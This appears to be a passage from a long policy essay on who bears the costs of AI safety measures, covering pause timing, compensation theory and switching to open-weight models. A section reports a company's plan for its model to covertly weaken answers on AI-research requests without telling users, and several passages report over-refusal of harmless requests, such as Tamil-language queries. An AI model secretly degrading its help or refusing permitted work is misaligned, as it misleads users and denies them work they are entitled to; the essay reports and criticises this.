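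He nevertheless wants governments and companies to start "building the brakes", so that they can slow down if the evidence shows they need to. He would expect a delay of at least several years in an idealised world where everyone obeyed a pause and it ended at the right time. He estimates that waiting is worthwhile as long as each year cuts the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, and he thinks early safety research could easily achieve that reduction. But he criticises advocates of restraint who would pause over a risk of 1% or less, or who demand something like a formal proof of safety before resuming. At *p* = 1%, a year's delay would have to remove about three-quarters of the risk to benefit the average living person.

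People probably disagree most about how much safety a delay can add. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* supposes that AI developed at full speed has a 75% chance of taking over irreversibly, and that good regulation could reduce this to about 40%. If these numbers were right, an 80-year-old who would die in a takeover should support any delay she had more than a 42% chance of surviving. For most people her age, that means several years. Someone who accepted these numbers would therefore want to slow down even on Bostrom's terms, which count only the interests of the living.

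Amodei is more hopeful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small", and complains that he asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. Many of today's 80-year-olds would not live to see the end of such a delay, though old people need not give up much for safety if Amodei is right.

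### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive. He warns at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that choosing the best date all things considered would involve other important factors. One is the people who might be born later. A catastrophe would prevent all their lives, but a delay of a few years would not. Carlsmith thinks leaving them out of a decision about humanity's whole future would be "a morally glaring omission".

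The same break-even calculation works for humanity as a whole if *m* is the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. Carlsmith puts this at 0.1%. At *p* = 10%, a year's delay would need to cut the risk from AI by only 0.09 percentage points, the same as for the 25-year-old. A delay that benefits humanity as a whole and healthy young adults can therefore still leave old people worse off, because they are more likely to die during it.

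Even on this view, waiting for perfect safety would be a mistake. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks. A head of government with a terminal illness might therefore be too eager to launch AGI. Bostrom instead worries that those in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, and that each new group will find its own reasons to delay the launch again.

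### Why nobody can compensate the dead

Someone who knew that a delay would kill her might refuse any sum in compensation because she would not be alive to spend it. The delay would then fail the Kaldor test. A payment to her family after her death would compensate only them for their loss.

A government could instead pay people in advance for the added risk, much as employers pay more for dangerous jobs. It would have to pay everyone over a certain age, because it can't tell which of them a cure would have saved. Some would think this a fair trade, but money is worth less to someone who has only months to use it. Proposals that address this problem mostly try to reduce the loss.

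One option is to exempt medical AI from a slowdown. Carlsmith discusses Anthony Aguirre's plan to give up AI that is general, autonomous and highly capable all at once, and to build narrower tools instead. Systems that design proteins or read scans could then keep improving. Carlsmith supports steering AI this way but expects it to sacrifice more of the benefits than Aguirre hopes. An exemption would also face the dual-use problem that led to biologists being blocked from Fable 5.

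A proposal from the AI Futures Project could help patients without singling out medicine. AI companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and perhaps 25% for safety research. They would have to publish most of that research. Drug companies and hospitals could then get more use out of existing models while better ones took longer to arrive.

Ordinary medical progress would also help by lowering *m*. Bostrom imagines that doctors expect to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with no more risk of dying first than they now face in less than ten years.

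Some advocates of a pause suggest cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. For an 80-year-old, a 50% chance of revival would cut *m* from 5% to 2.5% and the break-even from 4.7 points to 2.3. Carlsmith thinks the real chance is well below 50%. As he understands it, Alcor, which offers the service, has not shown that its method preserves the fine structure of connections in the brain. Researchers have a method that does, but Alcor doesn't use it.

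### Anthropic's six weeks

The delays that AI companies have accepted so far are tiny compared with those in these models. On 30 November 2026, along with the pause in releases, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said that no specific incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to work that included alignment.

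Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The group wants a much longer slowdown, so it has a reason to call this one small, but Lifland adds that the model probably underestimates the delay slightly.

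Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. The estimated delays are fairly short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

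The table combines these estimates with the break-even formula at *p* = 10%, assuming that cures would be delayed by the same number of days.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Cut needed for the average person | Cut needed for an 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 0.005 points | 0.03 points |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 0.07 points | 0.5 points |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |

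At 170,000 deaths a day, even a delay of two to three days could mean 340,000 to 510,000 deaths, if superintelligence would have immediately prevented all of them. But to make up for that, Anthropic would only have to lower the risk of human extinction by about one in 20,000. Moving 100 people to safety work might plausibly achieve this, though nobody can measure such a small change. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because a company that uses up its own lead has to end the pause once its competitors catch up.

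The AI Futures Project's main plan would require much more. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, someone who is 80 that year would have to live to 90 to see it, and only about 40% of American 80-year-olds do. At a starting risk of 10%, no gain in safety could make the wait worthwhile for her. At the group's illustrative figure of 75%, the wait would be worthwhile if the risk fell below about 38% over those ten years.

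## Whether the compensation tests justify the losses

The table compares the seven cases, measuring each against the baseline that the people who lost would choose, so their losses look about as large as they reasonably can. The fourth column roughly applies the Kaldor test.

| Who loses | Who gains | Baseline | Could the gainers pay? | What the losers received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists blocked from Fable 5 | Anyone an engineered epidemic might reach | Release without the block | Yes, if the model would help attackers a lot | A weaker model, then verified access for some |
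| Security defenders | Possible targets of hackers, including the defenders | The same models without safeguards | Probably, and some defenders gain overall | Verified access, wider since October |
| Users refused more often over language or identity | Hardly anyone | How the model treats other users | No, because there is little gain to share | Nothing, though some newer models refuse less |
| Firms and foreign users kept from Mythos and Fable | People who use the repaired software; few from the June order, if Anthropic is right | General release in April; access as it was on 11 June | Probably for the hold, doubtful for the order | Safer software; access again after 19 days |
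| Teenagers barred from Character.AI | Teenagers spared harm, and parents | Open-ended chat | Yes, unless attached users want very large sums | 27 days' notice and interactive stories |
| Developers under SB 53 | Anyone a catastrophic failure might reach | No state law | Probably, because the law costs them little | Exemption from the main duties for small firms |
| Old or ill people | Younger people and later generations | AI at full speed | Not if the losers would refuse any sum | Nothing |

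In most rows, whether the tests justify the losses depends on how much danger the measure removes. Refusals that vary with language are an exception. The extra refusals in Tamil mostly added no safety, so the remedy is to fix the model.

Slower AI is the hardest case to judge in money because it could change prices across the economy. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law describes a problem that Robin Boadway found in 1974. When prices change, the gainers' total gain in dollars can exceed the losers' total loss even though the gainers could not fully compensate the losers.

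The help people received had little to do with how much they lost. Small developers avoided most of a modest cost, while old people, who may lose decades of life, received nothing.

### If everyone takes a turn at losing

In 1941, Hicks defended leaving losers uncompensated. He argued that if a community made every change that passed the compensation test, almost everyone would very probably be better off after enough time. Harold Hotelling had made a similar argument about railways and bridges in 1938, which Cernea and Kanbur (2002) quote in *An Exchange on the Compensation Principle in Resettlement*. Hotelling wrote that refusing every change that hurt somebody would mean siding with the handweavers who tried to wreck the power looms.

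DeMartino, in *Harming Irreparably*, criticises this defence but thinks it is better than the usual one, because if everybody gains in the end, there are no losers left. DeMartino quotes the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who asks whether a person would rather be born into a society that forbids any innovation that hurts anyone, where income stays at $3 a day, or one that allows innovation, where income reaches $137 a day.

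The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that each new rule gives $100 to 60% of people, chosen at random, and takes $100 from everyone else. After one rule, 60% of people are ahead. After 25 rules about 85% are ahead, and after 101 rules about 98%. If a rule brings each person an average gain of *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*, the share of people ahead after *n* rules is roughly

Φ(*μ*√*n* / *σ*)

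where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its centre. But if the same 40% lose every time, each of them is $10,100 poorer after 101 rules, and more rules only make it worse.

In *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, Zerbe and Scott simulated many series of government projects. When every project did more good than harm, about 90% of people were ahead after roughly 20 projects. Further projects hardly raised that figure, because the simulated tax system charged the richest tenth about 70% of the cost. When forecasts were bad enough that each project had a 40% chance of doing net harm, an average of 78% of people still came out ahead.

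Losses did more damage when they made later losses more likely. Zerbe and Scott let each win raise a person's weight in the draw for the next project, and each loss lower it. When weights changed by less than 10% per project, at least nine in ten people came out ahead in 91% of the simulations. Across all simulations with changes below 30%, that happened in only 60%.

The defence also works only if each loss is small enough for people to recover from. AI safeguards may fail both conditions. A virologist will probably trigger the biology filter on every new model from every cautious company, because her subject will still be dangerous. She would need 2,000 other rules, each worth $5 a year to her, to make up for the $10,000 a year that the filter cost her in the earlier example. Someone who dies a year before a cure arrives cannot benefit from later policies at all.

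A defender could reply that the long run includes every policy, not just those about AI. A virologist in a rich country has gained from two centuries of machines that put other people out of work, and over her lifetime she may gain far more than she loses. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to forbid every change that leaves someone worse off. But the virologist would do even better under rules that allowed the changes and also made up for unusually large losses. Hotelling similarly thought losses that caused serious hardship called for compensation, or at least relief, and he would have accepted slower progress if neither was possible.

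*In Defense of the Kaldor-Hicks Criterion* (Mukoyama, 2023) shows that people could in theory arrange the compensation themselves. Those who expect to lose from a future policy buy securities that pay out if it is adopted, and those who expect to gain sell them. If the policy is unlikely and passes the Kaldor test, everyone can end up better off without the government redistributing anything. A biologist could have used such a security in 2024 to insure against losing access to AI models, but nobody seems to have sold one.

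### Whose dollars count for more

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so a drug company's wish to keep its tools counts for more than a doctoral student's. Some economists correct for this with distributional weights, which make a dollar count for more when it belongs to a poorer person. A common formula is

*w* = (*ȳ* / *y*)^*η*

where *y* is the person's income, *ȳ* is the average income, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The table applies it to the biologists' $20 million loss, assuming that the public, which gains $50 million, has average incomes.

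| Biologists' income | Weighted loss if *η* = 1 | Weighted loss if *η* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average | $40m | $57m |
| Average | $20m | $20m |
| Twice the average | $10m | $7m |

The weighted loss exceeds the public's gain only if the biologists are poor and *η* is high. But we cannot determine the right value of *η* by observation, because choosing it is partly a judgement about fairness. Economists adopted the compensation tests to avoid such judgements.

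Weights have also proved hard to use. The World Bank added them to its operational manual in 1980, but its staff hardly ever applied them, according to a 1990 account by Ian Little and James Mirrlees that Cernea and Kanbur quote. The staff were under pressure to lend, and an analysis that might stop a project was unwelcome.

Other economists would ignore income when judging a policy and deal with inequality through taxes. This seems reasonable for the general gap between rich and poor, but the tax authorities don't know which students have lost the use of a model.

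### Risks too small to measure

The public's $50 million is the least certain figure in the example because it depends on a change in risk too small to measure. Suppose it comes from the filter described at the start, which lowers the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 200,000. If all those deaths would be among the ten million people who benefit, each person's yearly risk of death falls by one in two million. At $10 million per life, that is worth $5 per person.

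One way round this is to ask how large the change would have to be. The disaster would cost $10 trillion at the same value per life, so a filter that costs $20 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance by

$20 million / $10 trillion = 1 in 500,000

If every expert thought the filter lowered the chance by at least one in 50,000, that would settle the matter, even if they disagreed on the exact figure. But an honest expert might give a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, and the company that imposes the filter usually has most of the evidence. Biologists can fairly ask the company to publish more, but asking it to remove the filter wouldn't avoid the uncertainty, because the case for removal depends on the same unknown number.

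### Losses that money can't repair

The compensation tests assume that enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. DeMartino thinks this ignores much of what people care about, such as their place in a community or their control over their own lives. Some of these losses call for an apology or public recognition instead of money, and some cannot be repaired. A foreign engineer who lost access under the June order to a model she had helped build might care more about an official admission that nationality was a poor test than about a refund.

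Economists usually reply that they are pricing small risks, not lives. Most people will accept a slightly higher chance of death for better pay or a shorter journey. This reply is less convincing when the risk is large. An 80-year-old who has to wait ten years for a cure has about a 60% chance of dying first, and she might ask for more compensation than any government could pay.

Another objection is that paying losers encourages people to invent or exaggerate losses. The Big Questions' *Efficiency Experts* (2010) gives the example of Bill, whose music keeps a neighbour awake. If Bill has to pay compensation, the neighbour has a reason to overstate the value of a good night's sleep, and perhaps to move closer to the noise. If Anthropic paid $20 for every harmless request it blocked, someone could write a program to send 1,000 harmless questions a day about anthrax and collect up to $20,000.

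Zerbe and Scott cite earlier work suggesting that finding losers and paying them usually costs more than a policy's entire net benefit. Compensation in kind avoids much of this problem. Access to a model that answers virology questions is worth a lot to a virologist and very little to someone who only wants money. The company would still have to screen applicants, because attackers would want access too, but it wouldn't have to work out what each applicant had lost.

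### Justifying a burden to the person who bears it

The objections so far mostly assume that a large enough total gain can justify one person's loss. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, an action is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. We test a principle by comparing individual people's objections, without adding them together. If we treat the public's gain as simply $5 each, we compare a biologist's objection to losing $10,000 with one person's objection to losing $5, even though ten million people would each lose that $5.

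However, the public gets a lower chance of death, and philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about how to count that. Some look at each person's prospects in advance. Here, they weigh a one-in-two-million chance of death against a certain loss of $10,000, so the biologist can reasonably reject the filter. Johann Frick defends a version of this view, which allows a vaccine that gives every child the best prospects even though a few children will die.

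Others look at how people's lives would actually turn out. If the disaster happens, someone dies whom the filter would have saved, and her objection is much stronger than that of a biologist who lost some research. But almost everything we do carries some risk of killing somebody. Unless we discount objections when the harm is unlikely, this view seems to forbid flying planes over houses.

Paying compensation can change the result. If each member of the public paid $2, each biologist would get $10,000, and nobody would have much reason to object. Kaldor left the decision to pay to politicians, but the payment may be what makes the filter acceptable to someone who judges people's prospects in advance.

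Comparing objections one at a time has strange results when both sides risk death. Suppose the one-year delay lowers the risk of a fatal launch from 10% to 8%, and a successful launch would give everyone an equally long life. The delay raises a 25-year-old's chance of being alive afterwards by about 1.9 percentage points and lowers an 80-year-old's by about 2.6. The 80-year-old has more to lose, so her objection is stronger, however many 25-year-olds there are. A 90-year-old loses almost 12 points, so one very old person could block a delay that helps nearly everyone else.

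Cernea and Kanbur discuss a similar problem with dams and other development projects. Even after officials have done their best to compensate people, a project may leave some poor people worse off, but cancelling it would leave other poor people as poor as before. Kanbur, who wrote that part of the exchange, calls this an "inescapable dilemma" and doesn't claim to solve it.

### Who owes the compensation

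A government that takes land for a road normally has to pay the owner, but when it bans a product, it usually owes nothing to the people who lose money. *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Coplan, 2018) argues that any regulation based on weighing costs against benefits should have to include compensation, mainly for people whom a weak rule fails to protect. When American officials set the limit for arsenic in drinking water, they accepted some cancer deaths because a stricter limit would have cost water suppliers too much. The same principle could apply to AI, so that if the public owes biologists compensation for a strict filter, perhaps biologists or the company owe the public compensation for a loose one.

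The case for holding the government responsible is strongest for the June order, because it took away a product people were already paying for and offered them no public evidence. A company that declines to sell something is in a different position. *Should Trade's 'Losers' be Compensated* argues that losing out to imports comes with taking part in a market and is not the loss of something people were entitled to. A firm that wanted Mythos in April had no right to it, just as a shop has no right to keep its customers.

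This is less convincing when people had good reason to rely on what they lost. Trebilcock, in *The political economy of policy transitions*, notes that losers have often made investments the old policy deliberately encouraged. If a company advertises a model for drug design and laboratories build their work around it, the company probably owes them at least some warning before restricting it.

There is also a practical reason not to charge the company for the whole loss. In the earlier example, the biology classifier cost harmless users about $100,000 for each malicious request it stopped. If the company had to pay that while everyone else got the benefit, it would be tempted to turn the classifier off. Taxpayers could cover most of the loss instead, since the classifier makes them safer too. A small refund from the company for each false positive would still give it a reason to improve the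 classifier.

### What the losers were given

| Form of help | Whom it reached | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Verified access | Mainly people and organisations that can document their work | First biologists after 11 weeks; security teams in about two business days, if they met the terms |
| Credits and cheap subscriptions | Often people who had lost nothing | At once for the first Glasswing partners |
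| Exemptions | Every developer below the revenue threshold | As soon as the law applied |
| Notice | Teenagers who had given their real age | 27 days before the deadline |
| Later correction | Patients, students and clinicians | Eight weeks |

Verified access comes closest to restoring what people lost, but it is slow and excludes people who can't prove who they are. Anthropic promised a broader access programme "soon" when it launched Mythos 5 in June, but verified security teams waited 17 weeks for it. Credits are easy to hand out, which may be why so many went to the wrong people.

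Exemptions and corrections reach everyone they cover because nobody has to apply. Anthropic's August correction probably helped more people than all its access programmes combined, though it did little for the professionals who had lost most. Exemptions work well for a law with a clear threshold, but a company can't exempt biologists from a filter without first identifying them.

Telling users about a limit takes little effort and can spare them wasted work. Fortune (2026) reported that, under the limits on AI research that Anthropic planned to hide, Fable 5 would have given users a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but a researcher who doesn't know about a limit may spend a week building on a bad answer instead of using another tool.

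### What compensation has achieved elsewhere

In *Dealing with Losers* (2014), Michael Trebilcock, a law professor at the University of Toronto, criticises economists for exposing bad policies and then expecting politicians to fix them, without asking how to deal with the people who would lose. In an excerpt published by Policy Options, he gives the example of Britain's abolition of slavery in 1833. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, almost 40% of the government's budget, and delayed freedom for everyone aged six or over. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted this to get the law through the House of Lords. The people who had been enslaved received no compensation. Compensation that makes a reform possible can therefore go to the people with the most power rather than those with the best claim.

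Trebilcock also describes grandfathering, which lets people continue under the old rules. When a profession raises its entry requirements, existing members usually keep their licences. An AI company could similarly let established customers keep an older filter for a year. But an attacker might need only one day with a looser filter, and could buy an established account to get it. Phasing in a rule also gives attackers time to act, so it suits harms that build up slowly, as with Character.AI's shrinking time limits.

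Even when the money goes to the losers, it may not restore what they had. In the other half of Cernea and Kanbur, Michael Cernea reports that development projects in India displaced more than 20 million people between 1950 and 1980, and that three-quarters of them ended up worse off. Payment for a house or a field doesn't replace a job or the neighbours who used to help. Cernea wants projects to invest in rebuilding people's livelihoods and give them a share of the benefits. For a small laboratory that has lost a model, the equivalent might be a collaboration with researchers who can use it, which would be worth more than credits for a model that won't answer its questions.

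Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to compensate workers who lost their jobs to imports. The program offered retraining and extra unemployment benefits to groups of workers who could show that imports had caused their job losses. The evidence on its results is mixed. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department found that participants earned less over four years than similar workers who had not taken part.

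In 2018, the economist Benjamin Hyman reached a more favourable conclusion using a method that better separated the programme's effect from differences between workers. The method relied on the fact that some officials approved more applications than others, and cases were assigned to them largely by chance. Hyman estimated that workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, even though they gave up about $10,000 while they trained. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

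Most people who lost from trade never got this help. In a 2013 study of the effects of Chinese competition on American regions, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that for each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, payments from the programme rose by only 23 cents per resident, while federal disability payments rose by about $8. This supports Kanbur's argument for general safety nets, which can reach people who cannot prove what caused their loss.

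In July 2022, Congress let the programme's authority to approve new groups of workers lapse, although people were still losing their jobs to imports. Biologists and security teams with verified access face a similar risk, because the company that grants the access can also withdraw it.

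## How groups that lose respond

A biologist whose questions Fable 5 blocks can complain to Anthropic or take them to another model. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A company that loses customers learns that something is wrong, but it usually needs complaints to find out what the problem is.

Hirschman thought people complain less when leaving is easy. In his example, a publicly funded school gets worse, and the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools if they can afford to. The school loses the people best able to explain what has gone wrong, and because public money keeps arriving, it has little reason to improve. AI companies could run into a similar problem. If the most demanding virologists stop using Claude, Anthropic will get fewer complaints about virology and record fewer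 blocks, even though the filter is no better. Loyalty can delay this, because people attached to a company may argue with it before they leave.

Some groups complain much more effectively than others, and Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is weaker in a small group whose members each have a lot at stake. The filter in the example is worth $5 a year to each of ten million people and costs each of 2,000 biologists $10,000. If one good letter to a legislator changes the filter's chance of surviving by half a percentage point, writing it is worth $50 to a biologist and 2.5 cents to a member of the public. The biologists will write and the public won't, although the public has more at stake in total.

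Large groups sometimes win. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull pointed out in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that retirees, patients and consumers have often secured representation, partly because people are more suspicious of narrow interests than of broad ones.

### Voting against a probable majority

People may also oppose a change because they can't tell whether they will lose from it. Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991) shows how this uncertainty can lead voters to reject a reform that would benefit most of them. Their example concerns trade, but an example about AI access could use the same proportions.

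Suppose a developer lets ten laboratories vote on a plan to loosen its filter for those it verifies and tighten it for the rest.

| Laboratories | What they know before the vote | What the change would do to each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | They will pass verification | Gain of $20,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | Gain of $20,000 |
| 4 | Nothing | Loss of $20,000 |

Six laboratories would gain and four would lose, for a total gain of $40,000. But six of them don't know which group they belong to. Each of those six has a one-in-three chance of gaining, so on average it expects

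(1/3 × $20,000) − (2/3 × $20,000) = −$6,667

They all vote no, and the change fails six votes to four. None of them has made a mistake or is unusually afraid of risk.

Uncertainty can also get an unpopular change adopted. Suppose that one laboratory knows it will gain $30,000, and that among the other nine, two will gain $30,000 and seven will lose $7,000. Each of the nine expects to gain about $1,200, so all ten vote for the change. Once the results are in, seven laboratories know that they lost and can vote to repeal it. But when voters reject a change, nobody finds out who would have gained, so they have no new reason to reconsider. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this uncertainty favours the status quo. They point to South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, where businesses were unenthusiastic about opening up trade until governments imposed it, and then became its strongest defenders.

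The model doesn't fit virologists very well, since they could tell on the day Fable 5 came out that they had lost. It fits better when a company announces a limit and nobody knows whose work it will affect.

### The concealed limits on AI research

Anthropic did this with Fable 5. Users could see when the model blocked a question about biology or cybersecurity, but not when it limited its help with building frontier AI models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, the 319-page safety document published with the model, as saying that Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively. To weaken the answers, Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, adjust signals inside the model, or use a lightly retrained version. The limits targeted work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models, and Anthropic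 expected them to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky models without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms.

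*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported a backlash within hours, including from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, called the secrecy "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase its power over them. Dean Ball thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype companies use to justify monopolistic behaviour.

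Anthropic apologised the next day, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and published a revised system card on 11 June. Anthropic kept the limit, but flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would see when this happened. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop blocking this kind of work altogether.

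Anthropic's reason for hiding the limit, which Willison also quotes, was that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its boundary, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build. It could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release the model sooner. Anthropic therefore warned in its apology that users might see more false positives. Some researchers whom the hidden limit would never have affected may now get answers from Opus 4.8 instead, though they will know when this happens.

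Anthropic met the AI researchers' main demand in about two days, while patients and students waited eight weeks for a better biology filter. Olson's argument explains some of the difference, since the researchers were few, had a lot to lose, and had large audiences online. Anthropic also only had to end the secrecy to meet their demand, whereas the biology filter needed new rules and new training data. But the researchers could complain only because the company had disclosed the limit. Tamil speakers have no similar disclosure showing that a model refuses their harmless requests more often.

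### Why hidden losses worry people who lose nothing

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect 0.03% of traffic, which means it would have weakened 300 answers in every million. If Fable 5 also answers 5% of requests poorly for ordinary reasons, or about 50,000 per million, then there is only about a 0.6% chance that the limit weakened any given poor answer. But the user who received it can't rule that out, and Anthropic's own estimate is the only evidence that the chance is so small.

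Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that this made the hidden limit worse than a much broader visible one. He writes that users worrying about 3% of their requests does far more damage than the model openly switching to Opus 4.8 on 0.3% of them. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a secretly weakened answer costs a user $100 because she may build on it, checking each request she worries about costs her $2, and a visible switch costs her $10.

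| Per million requests | Hidden limit | Visible limit, ten times as broad |
|---|---|---|
| Answers affected | 300 | 3,000 |
| Cost to the users affected | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Requests that users worry about | 30,000 | None |
| Cost of checking | $60,000 | None |
| Total | $90,000 | $30,000 |

In these invented figures, checking accounts for about two-thirds of the loss caused by the hidden limit, and people whose answers were fine bear nearly all of that portion.

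Mowshowitz thinks some of the anger was excessive, because every AI company already shapes its models' answers in ways that users can't see, such as by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. That is true, but someone who asks for a violent scene can see from the result that the model has toned it down, whereas a researcher may not notice deliberately weakened training code until an expensive experiment fails.

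Lambert praised the quick change to make the limit visible but wrote that it did not "fully address the trust that has been broken". He also reported that the episode had made the open-model builders he knew more determined to offer an alternative.

### Switching to open-weight models

Nobody seems to have measured how many people switch models after a refusal. The closest data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many models. Minevich (2026), in *The AI 'death zone' is here*, reports that by mid-July Chinese models processed 58% of the tokens American firms used on the service. American models' share of all traffic on OpenRouter had fallen from roughly 70% to about 30% in a year.

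Refusals probably explain little of this. Minevich, who works in venture capital, attributes the shift to price and performance. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) put the price difference at up to 50 times. The shift was also well under way before Fable 5 came out, and OpenRouter users have chosen a service that makes switching easy.

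Individual accounts describe switching to other models. Hugging Face moved its log analysis to GLM-5.2 after other models refused. Marble (2026), in *There is minimal downside to switching to open models*, mentioned the new safeguards on recent models but complained most about Anthropic's identity checks. He expected to be less productive for a while, but not to lose much. Trusted access also depends on checking who users are, so a programme meant to help people whom a filter blocks may drive some of them away.

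Amodei has acknowledged that strict safeguards can lose Anthropic business. Constantin reports him saying in October that biologists joke about how strict the company's biology safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against it. He was defending Anthropic's record by listing its sacrifices, so he had a reason to bring this up. But competitors very likely do mention it to drug companies that are choosing a model.

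### When the misuse moves too

A biologist can reduce her loss by switching to another model. In the filter example, the public gains $50 million and the biologists lose $20 million, for a net gain of $30 million. Suppose an open-weight model can do the blocked work, and switching to it costs each biologist $4,000 in computing and lost time, compared with the $10,000 she would lose by staying. If all the biologists switched and nobody else did, their total loss would fall to $8 million and the net gain would rise to $42 million.

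Attackers can switch as well, however. If a share *s* of the misuse that the filter would have stopped moves to other models, the net gain in millions of dollars is

50(1 − *s*) − 8

| Share of misuse that moves | Public's gain | Biologists' loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50m | $8m | $42m |
| 24% | $38m | $8m | $30m |
| 50% | $25m | $8m | $17m |
| 70% | $15m | $8m | $7m |
| 84% | $8m | $8m | $0 |
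| 90% | $5m | $8m | −$3m |

If 70% of the misuse moves, the net gain drops from the original $30 million to $7 million. At 90%, the filter does more harm than good, even though every biologist has found a cheaper way to cope with it.

The table assumes that attackers can do as much damage with the other model as with Claude. If *e* is the share of the damage they can still do, the formula becomes

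50(1 − *s* × *e*) − 8

When 90% of the misuse moves to a model that is half as useful to attackers, the filter still produces a net gain of $19.5 million. A filter on the best available model can be worth having even if nearly every attacker switches to another model, provided the alternatives are much weaker. That gap may not last long. In May, Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios reported, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Fable on important tests. Those tests don't necessarily measure how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

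Attackers have alternatives to safeguarded models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models with their built-in safeguards removed and 1,643 applications that used such models. A quarter of the applications were explicitly malicious.

When misuse moves to models that people run on their own computers, AI companies also lose the chance to notice it. Anthropic was able to report on five scientists' worrying research in September because the scientists had used Claude. If they had run an open-weight model themselves, Anthropic would have had nothing to investigate.

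### How the refusals entered politics

David Sacks used the refusals at Hugging Face to argue against any limits on American models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that such limits only made the United States less competitive. A month earlier, the administration in which Sacks had overseen AI policy had wanted stronger guardrails. It had issued the order against Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its cybersecurity safeguards.

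Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, took up Sacks's argument. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) accepted that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but wrote that a meaningful share of AI safety work now aims to stoke fear so that large companies can get rules that suit them. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his team had also just had its requests refused during an attack.

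Sacks is in effect claiming that we are in the bottom row of the table, where people could do nearly all the same misuse with other models. He is probably right about reading an attack log, but limits may still be useful on tasks that Chinese models do badly. When he says Chinese models handle a task "without issue", he seems to mean that they don't refuse it, which is no evidence that the task is safe.

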